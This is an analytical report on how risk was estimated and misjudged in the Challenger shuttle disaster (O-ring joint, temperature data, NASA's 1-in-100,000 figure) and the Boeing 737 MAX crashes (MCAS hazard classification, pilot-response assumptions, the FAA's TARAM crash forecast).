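If the chance of losing a shuttle is p on each flight and the flights are independent, the chance of at least one loss in 25 flights is 1 − (1 − p)²⁵. With p at 1 in 100,000, this comes to about 0.025%. With p at 1 in 100, it is about 22%. The estimates for boosters can go through the same calculation:

| Estimate | Failure rate | Chance of at least one failure in 25 flights |
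|---|---|---|
| Loss of a shuttle, NASA managers | 1 in 100,000 per flight | 0.025% |
| Booster failure, nuclear safety panel | 1 in 1,000, taken as per booster | 5% |
| Loss of a shuttle, working engineers | 1 in 100 per flight | 22% |
| Booster failure, 1983 Air Force report | 1 in 35 per flight | 52% |
| Booster failure, record of mature rockets | 1 in 50 per booster | 64% |

The accident was therefore nearly 900 times as probable under the engineers' figure as under the managers'. Someone who had been 99% sure of the managers' figure, and had given the remaining 1% to the engineers', should have been about 90% sure of the engineers' figure after the accident. The accident is much weaker evidence for choosing among the estimates in the last three rows, because a failure within 25 flights would not have been surprising under any of them.

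The 24 successful flights before Challenger were weak evidence of safety, because even at a risk of 1 in 100 per flight, the chance of 24 straight successes is 79%. But Feynman argued that if the true risk was not tiny, a reasonable number of flights would reveal trouble and near failures, which engineers could use to estimate the risk with ordinary statistics.

Richard Feynman made a rough calculation for the shuttle's main engines. They had failed seriously about 16 times in 250,000 seconds of operation, 13 times in the first half of that period and three in the second. Because the rate was falling, he guessed that at least one new kind of failure would appear in the next 250,000 seconds. Each engine ran for about 500 seconds per mission, so that period equaled 500 missions by one engine. The chance of a new kind of failure was therefore about 1 in 500 per engine per mission, and known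 problems would add to that risk.

Engineers disagreed among themselves, as well as with managers, about the risk of engine failure. Engineers at Rocketdyne, which made the engines, estimated it at 1 in 10,000. NASA's engineers at the Marshall Space Flight Center estimated 1 in 300, and an independent consultant thought 1 or 2 in 100 was reasonable.

### The booster joint

Each booster was a stack of cylindrical steel segments about 12 feet across. Where two segments met, a pair of rubber O-rings, each about a quarter of an inch thick, had to keep the burning gas inside. Putty protected the rings from the heat. The designers expected the pressure at ignition to squeeze the rings and tighten the seal.

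When the pressure inside the booster rose, the joint opened slightly and lifted the rubber O-rings off the surfaces they were meant to seal. This happened because the joint was three times as thick as the wall on either side, so the thinner wall bowed outwards. Engineers had discovered this effect, which they called "joint rotation", before the shuttle first flew. To maintain the seal, the rubber had to spring back into the widening gap within a fraction of a second. When engineers at Morton Thiokol, which built the boosters, asked the manufacturer of the O-rings for advice, the manufacturer said the rings were not meant for such use.

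Rubber stiffens in the cold and springs back more slowly, as Feynman demonstrated at a public hearing with a clamp and a glass of ice water. The second ring was meant to back up the first, but both relied on the same rubber to seal the same joint as it opened. A U.S. House of Representatives report called it doubtful that the second ring could have sealed at ignition in the joint that failed on Challenger. Every booster had this design flaw, and a cold launch made it more dangerous.

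### How erosion became a safety margin

On several flights before Challenger, hot gas burned into the O-rings (erosion) or escaped past them (blow-by). The design allowed for neither. NASA reviewed the damage before approving later launches.

On a flight in January 1985, gas eroded an O-ring to a depth of a third of its radius. In an experiment, a ring had not failed until someone cut it to a depth of one full radius, so NASA officials claimed "a safety factor of three". Feynman objected that engineers use this term for a structure that takes its expected load undamaged and could stand three times as much. If a beam in a new bridge cracks a third of the way through under the first ordinary load, the design has failed, even though the bridge is still standing.

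Engineers also had a mathematical model that agreed with the observed erosion. It calculated how much heat the gas delivered and assumed that erosion grew as the 0.58 power of that heat, an exponent chosen to fit data from a similar material. Some of those data points were at twice the fitted curve and others at half of it, so erosion twice as deep as predicted would not have been surprising. The strength of the gas jet also depended on unpredictable holes in the putty. Blow-by showed that a ring could fail to seal without eroding through, so it might fail even with the supposed safety margin intact.

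At a briefing on the seals, Feynman saw a list of recommendations that described the lack of a good second seal as "most critical". Further down, the same page stated that it was safe to continue flying, according to an analysis of existing data that turned out to be a computer model.

The engines had a similar history. The original rule limited an engine to half the time that two test engines had run without failure. Cracks then appeared in turbine blades, the earliest after the equivalent of 1,375 seconds at full power, and NASA made that time the limit for the blades. The last inspection to find no cracks in those blades had been at 1,100 seconds, so the cracks could have started well before the limit.

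### Damage and temperature

The night before the launch, NASA and Thiokol discussed the cold weather for three hours by teleconference. The coldest previous launch had been at 53°F (12°C), and Thiokol's engineers advised against flying below that. NASA officials at Marshall challenged them, and Thiokol's managers overruled their own engineers. The temperature at launch was about 31°F, just below freezing.

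The participants discussed whether earlier O-ring damage was related to temperature. Of 23 flights with usable records, seven had damage in these joints, at launch temperatures from 53°F to 75°F. The participants looked only at those seven and saw no clear trend. But the 16 flights without damage had all launched at 66°F or above. All four of the coldest launches had damage, compared with three of the other 19. If temperature made no difference, the chance that the four coldest launches would all be among the seven damaged flights would be about 1 in 250. A University of Waterloo statistics handout uses the episode to show what can happen when people judge a trend from part of the data.

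Siddhartha Dalal, Edward Fowlkes and Bruce Hoadley analysed the full set in 1989. Each flight had six main O-rings in these joints, and they used logistic regression, which relates the odds of damage to another variable. If p is the chance that a given ring is damaged at a launch temperature of t degrees Fahrenheit, their fitted equation was

log(p / (1 − p)) = 5.085 − 0.1156t.

The model gives each ring about a 3% chance of damage at 75°F, 26% at 53°F and 82% at 31°F. On the morning of the launch, it would have predicted damage to about five of the six rings. Most damaged rings had still held, so the statisticians also assessed the risk of the further steps from damage to disaster. They estimated at least a 13% probability of catastrophic joint failure at 31°F and at least 2% at 60°F. The 60°F estimate is at least 2,000 times NASA's 1 in 100,000.

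There are good reasons to doubt that NASA should have had the 13% figure in January 1986. It required extrapolating the equation to 22 degrees below the temperature of any previous launch, and the data don't guarantee that the curve keeps its shape there. A student re-analysis by Jackson, for a slightly warmer 36°F, gave a 95% interval from one damaged ring to all six.

The statisticians also knew which part had failed and that cold was a suspected cause. Someone looking for danger in 1985 would have had to choose among 2,369 critical items. If each had a similar record and none was affected by temperature, about nine would still, by chance, have shown a pattern as striking as the O-rings did. But Thiokol's engineers had already singled out the joint and the cold, for physical reasons, before the launch. A plot of all 23 flights would have supported them even without a regression.

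### An estimate or an aspiration

NASA's figure of 1 in 100,000 for the chance of losing a shuttle was wrong by a factor of about a thousand. The evidence mostly suggests that it was a goal people came to quote as a fact, rather than a failed attempt to quantify the risk. Silveira called it an objective, and the engine manager gave it under questioning after writing that the risk could not be quantified. People also used the same figure for a part and for the whole vehicle.

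Before the accident, NASA commissioned some small studies to calculate shuttle risk, but required the analysts to treat its own experts' opinions as data, according to Paté-Cornell and Dillon. The experts put booster failure at 10⁻⁵ per flight without a formal analysis. The studies estimated the chance of losing the shuttle at one in several thousand, at least ten times the managers' figure but still much too low. The 1988 National Academies panel found that earlier estimates of shuttle risk rested almost entirely on subjective judgment, although relevant test data and engineering analyses were available.

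The managers' estimate of 1 in 100,000 is poor evidence about how well probabilistic risk assessment works, because it did not come from such an assessment. The commissioned studies are better evidence, and they show how easily a client can control the result by supplying the most important input. After 1986, analysts had more freedom and more data, and their assessments put the risk at roughly 1 in 100.

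Ullian's count did better than either, and it required no knowledge of joint rotation. His 121 failures included rockets lost to design mistakes as well as to broken parts. A record of whole rockets includes both automatically, whereas an analyst who builds an estimate from parts has to think of each mistake. The weakness of such a count is that someone must decide how closely the new rocket resembles the old ones, and NASA and the nuclear safety panel disagreed about that.

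It is also hard to show that the 1 in 100,000 estimate contributed to the launch decision. In accounts of the teleconference, people argued about rubber and temperature, not about the overall risk to the shuttle. The estimate had a clearer role in the disputes over explosive charges and plutonium. Jones makes the broader claim that abandoning risk analysis led NASA to a dangerous design, with the crew cabin beside the rockets and no means of escape. That may be right, but Jones also describes strong political pressure to cut launch costs, and NASA might have disregarded a risk calculation under that pressure.

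### Vaughan's explanation

Feynman suspected that NASA's leaders had exaggerated the shuttle's merits to win funding from Congress and then preferred not to hear about problems. He called this only a theory and admitted that many people had told him it was wrong. Jones summarises *The Challenger Launch Decision*, a book by the sociologist Diane Vaughan, who also expected to find misconduct at first. She found that managers had mostly followed NASA's rules, even in decisions that the presidential commission considered violations.

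In her account, each flight that came back with damaged O-rings made such damage seem more normal. Engineers and managers examined it through the standard process, classed it as an acceptable risk and flew again. She called this pattern the "normalization of deviance". Pressure to keep up the launch schedule made this easier, and the division of work between organisations hid how serious the problem had become. After the accident, key decision makers still maintained that they had been right to accept the O-ring risk.

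People who already regarded erosion as normal could see the remaining two-thirds of the radius as a margin, which explains the "safety factor of three" better than dishonesty does. This explanation fits less well with the shuttle's flight software, where Feynman found no such drift in standards. A separate group tested each new version as a sceptical customer would, and treated any error it found as very serious. The software and booster groups worked for the same agency under the same schedule, so pressure alone can't account for what happened to the boosters.

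Vaughan's account also makes it doubtful that a better estimate would have been enough. The nuclear safety panel had brought its estimate of 1 in 1,000 to NASA several times before the accident. According to the Los Angeles Times, the two sides were apparently still trying to settle their disagreement when Challenger launched.

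## How the 737 MAX flight software was classified as a hazard

On October 29, 2018, a Boeing 737 MAX flown by the Indonesian airline Lion Air crashed into the Java Sea shortly after take-off from Jakarta, killing all 189 people aboard. On March 10, 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa, killing 157. On both flights, a faulty sensor reading set off the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that could push the aircraft's nose down automatically. Years before the crashes, Boeing had rated false activations of MCAS "major" in normal flight, the second-lowest of aviation's four severity classes, because it expected pilots to notice and correct them within seconds.

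### What MCAS did

The 737 MAX has larger engines than the previous generation of 737s. The US accident investigator, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), took part in both foreign inquiries. According to its report *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), Boeing found early in the design that the new engines and their housings tended to push the nose up at a high angle of attack. The angle of attack is the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air, and if it becomes too large, the wing stalls and loses lift.

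Boeing added MCAS to counteract this tendency. An FAA advisory board wrote that the aim was to keep the handling consistent with earlier 737s. After the crashes, the FAA convened the Joint Authorities Technical Review, a group of experts from its own staff, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, to examine how it had approved the flight controls. The group's report, *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), said that without such software the aircraft's handling at high speed might not have met the FAA's certification requirements.

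Pilots raise and lower the nose with the control column, which moves hinged panels on the tail called elevators. They can also tilt the whole horizontal stabilizer, the small wing that carries the elevators. Tilting it, or "trimming", lets them hold a steady course without constantly pulling or pushing on the column. They normally trim with electric switches on the control wheel, but can also turn a trim wheel by hand. MCAS moved the stabilizer without a command from the pilots:

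1. The pilots are flying manually with the flaps retracted, and the angle-of-attack reading exceeds a threshold that depends on speed.
2. MCAS tilts the stabilizer to lower the nose, at 0.27 degrees per second and by up to 2.5 degrees at low speed.
3. Once the reading falls below the threshold, MCAS returns the stabilizer to its earlier position.
4. If the pilots use their trim switches, MCAS stops. If the reading is still too high five seconds later, MCAS starts again.

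The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but a high reading from one was enough to activate MCAS. If that sensor stuck at a high value, the reading would stay high even after the nose dropped, so MCAS would push the nose down again each time the pilots corrected it.

On the Lion Air flight, the left sensor read about 20 degrees higher than the right one. After the crew retracted the flaps, MCAS lowered the nose for 10 seconds, about the time it takes to move the stabilizer 2.5 degrees. It later lowered the nose more than 20 times in six minutes. On the Ethiopian flight, the left reading jumped to 74.5 degrees, 59 degrees above the right.

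### How MCAS gained authority

Boeing first assessed false activations of MCAS, the flight software, in late 2012, when pilots flew them in an engineering simulator. MCAS then worked only at high speed and could move the stabilizer by no more than 0.6 degrees. Satcom Guru, an aviation engineer's blog, quotes the Indonesian accident report on the simulator tests.

Flight tests then revealed unacceptable behaviour near the stall at low speed. In March 2016 Boeing decided to extend MCAS to low speeds, where it raised the limit on stabilizer movement to 2.5 degrees, more than four times the original. MCAS moved the stabilizer at 0.27 degrees per second, so if the pilot did nothing, the original version would have reached its limit after about two seconds, and the new version after about nine. The longer movement made it much more important for the pilot to intervene.

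The NTSB reported that after Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds, pilots evaluated the hazards again in a motion simulator and Boeing kept the same severity class. But the Joint Authorities Technical Review found no documented safety analysis of MCAS after Revision C of its requirements, which covered only the high-speed version. The FAA certified the aircraft with Revision E. Boeing regarded high speed as the critical case and saw no need to revise the written analysis. Both accounts can be true if pilots repeated the simulator exercise without anyone reworking the analysis.

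Around the same time, Boeing removed the description of MCAS from the draft manual for flight crews. As a result, the FAA board that decided what training pilots needed was not fully aware of the system.

### What the severity class allowed

According to investigators who examined its analysis, Boeing rated false activation of the software as major in the normal flight envelope, the range of speeds and manoeuvres that an aircraft routinely uses, and as hazardous in the wider operational envelope, which includes conditions that aircraft seldom meet. The FAA's *Boeing 737 MAX Reading Room* lists a document on the stabilizer trim system but gives no revision, so the listing does not show which version of the analysis it is.

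To meet the hazardous limit of 10⁻⁷ per flight hour, Boeing took credit for how rarely the aircraft would be in the wider envelope, which it put at 1 in 1,000:

10⁻³ (in the wider envelope) × 10⁻⁴ (false activation per hour) = 10⁻⁷

MCAS could malfunction once in 10,000 hours and still meet the limit for the hazardous rating. Satcom Guru pointed out that this more serious rating allowed ten times as many malfunctions as the less serious one.

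The Joint Authorities Technical Review considered this a non-standard use of the figure, which it thought was meant for choosing flight tests. The multiplication is also valid only if the two events are independent, which is doubtful here because software that repeatedly pushes the nose down may itself take the aircraft out of its normal envelope.

The ratings mattered for the choice of a single sensor. According to Satcom Guru, the declared malfunction rate for one angle-of-attack sensor was 10⁻⁵ per hour:

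| Rating of a false activation | Highest rate allowed per flight hour | Would one sensor at the declared rate be enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Major | 10⁻⁵ | Yes, just |
| Hazardous, with the 1-in-1,000 credit | 10⁻⁴ | Yes |
| Hazardous, without the credit | 10⁻⁷ | No, it fails 100 times too often |
| Catastrophic | 10⁻⁹, and never from a single failure | No, at any failure rate |

The software could not compare the two sensors and reject a bad reading. The same engineer argued that a hazardous rating without the credit would have required Boeing to use two sensors and two separate hardware paths, and that the flight control computers already had the processors to do it.

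A major rating also calls for less analysis, and the FAA saw little of the reasoning about MCAS. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that the FAA received only a summary of the hazard assessment, too late to influence the design, while the important assumptions stayed in Boeing's internal documents. The FAA also lets some Boeing employees check compliance on its behalf. It first kept the review of safety documents related to MCAS for itself, then delegated it to this group of about 1,500 people, which was overseen by an FAA office of 45.

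It is hard to say how much the severity class contributed to this. Boeing's engineers also considered MCAS familiar because a military tanker already used a version of it, and the FAA office was short of staff. But the review's members recommended that manufacturers describe every change of function early "regardless of the preliminary functional hazard classification", so they evidently saw a danger in manufacturers using the class to decide what to tell the regulator.

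### What Boeing assumed about pilots

Boeing expected pilots to recognise a false activation from the moving trim wheel, the heavier control column and the change in flight path. It allowed them four seconds, one to notice the malfunction and three to react. In that time the stabilizer would move about 1.1 degrees, which Boeing considered manageable. The four seconds came from FAA guidance for test pilots, who know which failure is coming and what to do. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found no studies that supported the guidance. A NASA study had found that airline pilots took substantially longer to respond to abnormal events, even when they expected them.

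The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) describes a simulator test in which a Boeing pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond to a false activation of MCAS and called the outcome catastrophic. The final version of MCAS could move the stabilizer the full 2.5 degrees in 10 seconds. One slow response cannot show how often pilots will be slow, but it was a warning to Boeing because this was a professional test pilot, and the hazard rating depended on ordinary pilots responding in less than half that time.

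Boeing also concluded that pilots could return to level flight with the column alone. On its earlier aircraft, pulling the column back cut off the stabilizer motor if it was pushing the nose down. Satcom Guru explains that MCAS bypassed this cut-off, so the stabilizer kept moving however hard the pilot pulled. A false stall warning also made the column much harder to pull. The Joint Authorities Technical Review thought a fuller FAA review would probably have shown that the stabilizer could overpower the elevators.

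Boeing judged that repeated activations of the software were no worse than one because it assumed that pilots would fully re-trim the aircraft after each. FAA flight-test guidance likewise assumed that pilots would take "immediate action" to relieve heavy control forces. But if a crew reverses only 1.5 degrees of each 2.5-degree stabilizer movement, three activations leave the stabilizer 3 degrees out of position. The Ethiopian Airlines captain only partly countered the first activation. The Lion Air crew countered more than 20 but did not fully correct the last few.

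The most serious omission from Boeing's simulator tests was the other alerts. The tests simulated only the stabilizer's movement, but a faulty angle-of-attack reading also disturbed the stall warning and the airspeed and altitude displays. On both accident flights, the captain's control column began shaking to warn of a stall, and alerts indicated that the left and right instruments disagreed. The pilots had to work out which problem to deal with while MCAS was lowering the nose.

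The pilots were the safeguard against an MCAS malfunction, but the faulty sensor that activated MCAS also set off warnings that made it harder for them to respond. The two failures were therefore dependent, and the pilots' chance of success in a simulator without those warnings was a poor guide to their chance in flight.

Boeing analysed combinations of sensor failures, but the Joint Authorities Technical Review found that the company looked only at what it considered the worst case, in which one sensor fails completely and the other gives a false reading. Because that case was already catastrophic, Boeing did not update the analysis after adding MCAS. It never examined the simpler case of one false reading, which occurred on both flights that crashed.

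### Why a better sensor failure rate would not have helped

The chance of a crash from this cause is a product of two terms:

P(crash) = P(false activation) × P(crew does not recover, given false activation)

Boeing's rating in effect treated as negligible the chance that a crew would fail to recover after a bad sensor reading activated MCAS. The NTSB described three flights on which this activation happened. Two crashed, and the third was the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight, on which a different crew recovered. Three flights are too few for a good estimate, but two crashes in three flights are hard to reconcile with a negligible chance.

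Satcom Guru puts the actual malfunction rate of the sensors at about 10⁻⁷ per hour, a hundredth of the declared rate of 10⁻⁵. Even at this lower rate, the aircraft would be unsafe if half of crews failed to recover, because crashes would occur at 5 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, 50 times the limit for catastrophic failures. At least 99 in 100 crews would have to recover to stay within the limit, or 9,999 in 10,000 at the declared rate.

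The same engineer counted 30 cases of false high readings from the sensors on Boeing aircraft over 18 years, none of which led to a significant incident before the 737 MAX. That record was good evidence of how often the sensors failed, but little evidence of what would happen once MCAS could respond to a bad reading by moving the stabilizer. The main error was therefore in the severity class and the model of pilot behaviour behind it. Although a sensor could fail at random, MCAS's response to the bad reading was a design flaw present in every 737 MAX.

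### Whether the crews could have recovered

Investigators broadly agreed that MCAS and its single-sensor design contributed to both crashes. They disagreed about how much weight to give the pilots.

The NTSB concluded in 2019 that Boeing had not adequately considered how several simultaneous alerts would affect pilots. The Joint Authorities Technical Review reached a similar conclusion but gave more weight to the fragmented safety analysis and the FAA's limited knowledge of MCAS. Staff of the House committee's Democratic majority were harsher, blaming faulty assumptions and management failures at both Boeing and the FAA. They also accused the FAA of "regulatory capture", meaning it had come to serve the company it regulated.

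Molloy (2019) reported in *Lion Air Flight 610* that Indonesian investigators listed nine factors that contributed to the crash. Karmini and Mason (2019) summarised the investigators' findings in *Lion Air crash report points to Boeing, pilots, maintenance* as a combination of design flaws, inadequate training and maintenance problems. Pilots had never learned how to respond quickly to malfunctions of the automated system.

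The Ethiopian report of December 2022 gave one probable cause, the repeated nose-down commands from MCAS after a faulty sensor reading. Fear of Landing's *Controversy Surrounds Final Report on Ethiopian flight 302* quotes the report as calling the activation "unrecoverable". The NTSB disagreed, arguing in comments reported in Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues* that appropriate crew management "would have allowed the crew to recover the airplane". French investigators also published separate comments, a step that Flightradar24 called highly unusual.

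The NTSB also objected that an impact, most likely with a bird, had broken off the sensor's vane, and that the Ethiopian report left out the evidence for this. It added that Boeing had sent airlines information about MCAS four months before the second crash. After the Lion Air accident, the FAA had ordered a revised procedure telling pilots to switch off the stabilizer motor and leave it off.

The Ethiopian pilots discussed the cut-off switches, and the flight data indicate that they used them. But the stabilizer was still out of position, so they had to keep pulling on the column. With the motor off, they could move the stabilizer only by turning a wheel by hand, which takes more force the faster the plane is flying and the further the stabilizer is out of position. About half a minute before impact, brief electric trim commands reached the stabilizer, which suggests that the switches were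 on again. MCAS then pushed the nose down once more.

The previous Lion Air flight supports the NTSB's view that recovery was possible. Its captain switched off the motor, turned it back on, saw the problem return and switched it off for the rest of the flight. But a hazard rating must account for how often crews will recover, and the fact that a procedure can work is weak evidence that nearly every crew will carry it out in time. The NTSB's criticism of the Ethiopian crew is therefore compatible with its earlier criticism of Boeing.

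### The case that Boeing followed the rules

Both Boeing and the FAA have suggested that the certification complied with FAA regulations. The NTSB's findings give this some support. It found that Boeing's assumptions about pilots were consistent with the regulations and guidance, and Boeing told the NTSB that it used the same assumptions for all its models. Satcom Guru, though very critical of the result, says the assumption that pilots would stop a runaway stabilizer in time had worked for 60 years. It found no sign that Boeing's engineers had hidden anything in the safety assessment.

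But that record came from aircraft on which pulling the column stopped the stabilizer, so it was weaker evidence for MCAS. The guidance let manufacturers rely on crews to respond correctly partly because manufacturers had to show that their controls and warnings were designed to minimise crew errors. The regulation also required their analysis to consider the warnings a crew would receive. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that Boeing had departed from its own instructions, which called for removing a hazard or adding protection before relying on pilots.

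The defence is therefore reasonable for the general assumptions about pilots but weaker for the way Boeing applied them to MCAS. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure saw two crashes of a compliant aircraft model in less than five months as evidence in themselves that the regulatory system needed repair.

### What has changed in certification

Regulators grounded the 737 MAX for about 20 months. The FAA listed the reliance on one sensor and the repeated commands as the first two safety issues in its review of the redesign. Before the aircraft could return to service, the FAA required new software to prevent false activations, an alert for when the sensors' readings disagree, revised crew procedures and rerouted stabilizer wiring.

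In September 2019 the NTSB recommended that the FAA make manufacturers consider every alert that could accompany a failure before assuming that pilots would respond correctly. It also recommended that the FAA develop tested methods for checking such assumptions and write them into its rules. Sumwalt (2019), in *Aviation Safety and the Future of Boeing's 737 MAX*, told the Senate that the Indonesian investigators had repeated all seven NTSB recommendations. The Joint Authorities Technical Review proposed that the FAA examine every hazard rated major whose main safeguard is the crew, to see whether it could be catastrophic.

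The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which Congress passed in December 2020, bars the FAA from delegating the review of a safety assessment for a critical design feature until it has reviewed and validated the assessment's assumptions about human factors. Manufacturers must also tell the FAA about any system that, like MCAS, can operate important flight controls without a command from the crew.

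The FAA's 2024 guidance still lets analysts assume that the crew will respond as needed, provided the response is manageable, so an airliner's calculated failure probability can depend on an unquantified judgement about pilots.

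## The FAA's crash forecast after the first 737 MAX accident

Five weeks after the Lion Air crash of October 2018, FAA analysts forecast about 15 more 737 MAX crashes over the life of the fleet if Boeing never corrected the MCAS flight software. The FAA let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing prepared new software, and the Ethiopian Airlines crash occurred 14 weeks after the forecast.

The FAA estimated a 1 in 100 chance that a crew would fail to recover, a possibility that Boeing's hazard rating had in effect ignored. That estimate turned out to be the weakest input to the FAA's forecast.

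### How the method works

The FAA uses the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology (TARAM) when a safety problem appears in aircraft already in service. An undated draft revision of the FAA's *Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology (TARAM) Handbook* gives this formula for failures that occur at a constant rate:

expected deaths = F × U × N × T × CP × FIR × EO

- F is how often the triggering event occurs per flight hour.
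- U is the number of hours each aircraft flies per day.
- N is the number of aircraft (the handbook uses the symbol Σ).
- T is the number of days.
- CP is the conditional probability that the event leads to a particular accident, such as a crash.
- FIR, the "fatal injury ratio", is the number of deaths in such accidents divided by the number of people aboard.
- EO is the number of people aboard.

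The first four terms give the expected number of triggering events. Multiplying by CP gives the expected number of accidents, and the last two terms convert accidents into deaths. If the analyst leaves out EO, the result is in "weighted events", where an accident counts as 1 if it kills everyone aboard and 0.1 if it kills a tenth of them.

A design flaw is hard to fit into this formula because it is present on every flight, so it has no frequency of its own. The draft advises analysts to use the frequency of another event in the chain. For MCAS, that event would be a false high reading from an angle-of-attack sensor. CP would then have to cover both the software's response to the reading and the crew's response to the software.

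The Columbian, a newspaper, reported that a result above 0.02 requires the FAA to issue at least an airworthiness directive, a mandatory order about an unsafe aircraft. The result is measured in weighted events over the remaining life of the whole fleet, so 0.02 means roughly a 1 in 50 chance that the problem will ever destroy an aircraft and kill everyone aboard. The draft handbook applies this guideline to aircraft carrying fewer than 150 people. For larger aircraft, the guideline is three expected deaths, which is the same risk for an aircraft carrying exactly 150. The FAA, however, describes these values as guidance and says they do not compel it to act.

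### The forecast of December 2018

The analysis is dated December 3, 2018. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, it assumed that the fleet would grow to 4,800 aircraft and have a life of 30 years, and that 1 crew in 100 would fail to respond properly when MCAS activated falsely. The committee's staff wrote that the forecast already allowed for the emergency directive the FAA had sent to pilots.

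The FAA forecast 15.4 crashes and 2,921 deaths over the fleet's life, which The Columbian gives as 30 to 40 years. That is an average of one crash every two or three years.

These figures imply about 190 deaths per crash. The FAA used a fatal injury ratio of 1.05 because it expected a crash to kill everyone aboard and some people on the ground. If 15.4 is the number of weighted events, it corresponds to 14.7 crashes, so the unit makes little difference. The forecast of 15.4 was 770 times the guideline of 0.02, and the forecast number of deaths was nearly 1,000 times the draft's guideline of three.

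### The decision to rely on pilots

The FAA issued its emergency directive eight days after the Lion Air crash, weeks before the date on the analysis, so the forecast cannot have prompted the directive, although The Columbian's account suggests that it did. In written answers printed with a U.S. House of Representatives hearing, the FAA said that by then it had also decided to require a design change. The main open question was how long airlines could fly the aircraft before the change was ready.

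The FAA's Seattle office presented the analysis to its Corrective Action Review Board, a group of experts that decides how to deal with such problems, on November 28, December 12 and February 6. The first meeting was before December 3, so the board presumably saw an early version. A Boeing safety engineer attended all three meetings as an observer. On February 13, 2019, the manager of the Seattle office and Boeing's chief project engineer for the 737 MAX signed a correction schedule based on the TARAM results.

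In late November 2018, a Boeing official told a pilots' union that the new software might take about six weeks. The FAA expected it by July 2019. Boeing delivered nearly 150 more aircraft between the two crashes, which brought the fleet to 387.

In the meantime, safety depended largely on pilots following the directive. Ali Bahrami, the FAA's head of aviation safety, defended this to staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure by saying that "pilots are part of the system". He also said he was not familiar with the forecast's details. In February 2019, he and other FAA officials had described the Lion Air crash to two senior members of Congress as a "one-off", which is hard to reconcile with a forecast of 15 more crashes. The FAA would not tell the committee who had known of the analysis.

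### One crew in a hundred

The forecast number of crashes is proportional to the share of crews that fail. The same calculation would have given 154 crashes if that share had been 1 in 10, and 770 if it had been 1 in 2.

The forecast also shows roughly how often the FAA expected MCAS to activate falsely. If the only conditional probability in the calculation was the 1 in 100 chance that a crew would fail to respond correctly, 15.4 crashes imply 1,540 false activations. Over 30 years and 4,800 aircraft, that is about one every 94 years per aircraft.

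The FAA's rate of false activations was close to the actual rate, perhaps because the FAA had derived it from the two Lion Air flights. The 737 MAX entered service in May 2017. If deliveries rose steadily to about 237 aircraft at the time of the Lion Air crash and then to 387 by March 10, 2019, the fleet had flown about 280 aircraft-years by that date. At the FAA's rate, three false activations would be expected in that time, and investigators described three flights on which one occurred. At a crew failure rate of 1 in 100, three activations should have caused 0.03 crashes, but they caused two. The error in the forecast was therefore almost entirely in the crew failure rate.

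The House committee's staff called the FAA's assumption a gross overestimate of pilots' performance. They cited the simulator test in which a Boeing test pilot had responded too slowly. Boeing had noted this test in at least six internal documents but could find no record of telling the FAA, so the FAA's analysts may not have known about it.

The FAA knew that one of the two Lion Air crews had failed to recover. Neither crew had received the directive, and it was reasonable to expect that pilots who had would do better. But to cut the failure rate from 1 in 2 to 1 in 100, the directive would have had to prevent 98% of the failures. Two flights are a poor basis for estimating the original rate, and other crews might have recovered from a false activation without anyone counting it.

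In the draft handbook, the FAA recommends that analysts apply their forecast's inputs to the period before the analysis and compare the result with what happened. This check might have exposed the problem. The fleet had flown about 170 aircraft-years by the time of the Lion Air crash. The forecast's crash rate gives 0.018 crashes over that period, or about a 1 in 55 chance of a crash. The directive was not yet in effect, which could explain some of the gap between the forecast rate and the actual crash, and a single accident can be bad luck. But the analysts would have needed a good reason to expect the directive to reduce the risk that much.

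### The risk before the fix

A forecast of 15 crashes over several decades does not directly give the risk over the next few months. If the crashes are spread evenly over 4,800 aircraft and 30 years, the rate is

15.4 / (4,800 × 30) ≈ 0.000107 crashes per aircraft-year.

Between December 3, 2018, and March 10, 2019, the fleet grew from about 277 aircraft to 387 and flew roughly 88 aircraft-years. Multiplying that by the rate gives 0.0094, so the forecast implied about a 1% chance of a crash in the 97-day period that ended with the Ethiopian Airlines crash.

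This rough calculation assumes that all 4,800 aircraft fly for the full 30 years, but airlines would receive them gradually. If the average fleet were half that size, the rate would double and the chance would be about 2%. If each aircraft had a life of 40 years, the chance would be 0.7%. The calculation also assumes that aircraft fly the same number of hours each year and that crews neither improve with experience nor forget the directive.

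The draft handbook has a separate guideline that expected deaths while a problem is being corrected should not exceed three for an aircraft of this size. The table shows how the assumption about crews affects the chance of a second crash and the time this guideline allows for a correction.

| Share of crews that fail | Crashes over the fleet's life | Chance of a crash, December 3 to March 10 | Time until three expected deaths |
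|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 15.4 | 1% | 5 months |
| 1 in 10 | 154 | 9% | 19 days |
| 1 in 2 | 770 | 38% | 4 days |

At 1 in 100, the three deaths would be reached around the start of May 2019, about two months before the fix was due. At 1 in 10, nobody could have written, tested and installed new software in time.

### Whether the forecast justified grounding

Critics have concluded that the forecast was far too low, but still high enough that the FAA should have grounded the aircraft. The evidence for the first claim is strong. A second crash within 14 weeks was about 40 times as likely if half of crews failed as if 1 in 100 did, and the comparison with the three known activations also supports this conclusion.

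The FAA's forecast of 15 crashes is a weaker argument for grounding the aircraft than it seems. The total is large because it covers thousands of aircraft over several decades, and Boeing had not yet built most of them. The forecast was an overwhelming reason for a software change, which the FAA had already decided to require. Whether to ground the aircraft depends more on the risk to people flying before that change.

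The draft handbook sets guidelines for a passenger's risk of death per flight hour. If the risk is above 10⁻⁶ (one in a million), the FAA should consider urgent action and keep passenger flights to a practical minimum. Above 10⁻⁵, the aircraft should not carry passengers. If each aircraft flew 3,000 hours a year, the December forecast implied a risk of about 4 × 10⁻⁸, far below both limits. At a crew failure rate of 1 in 2, the risk would have been about 2 × 10⁻⁶, high enough for the FAA to consider urgent action but not to ban passenger flights.

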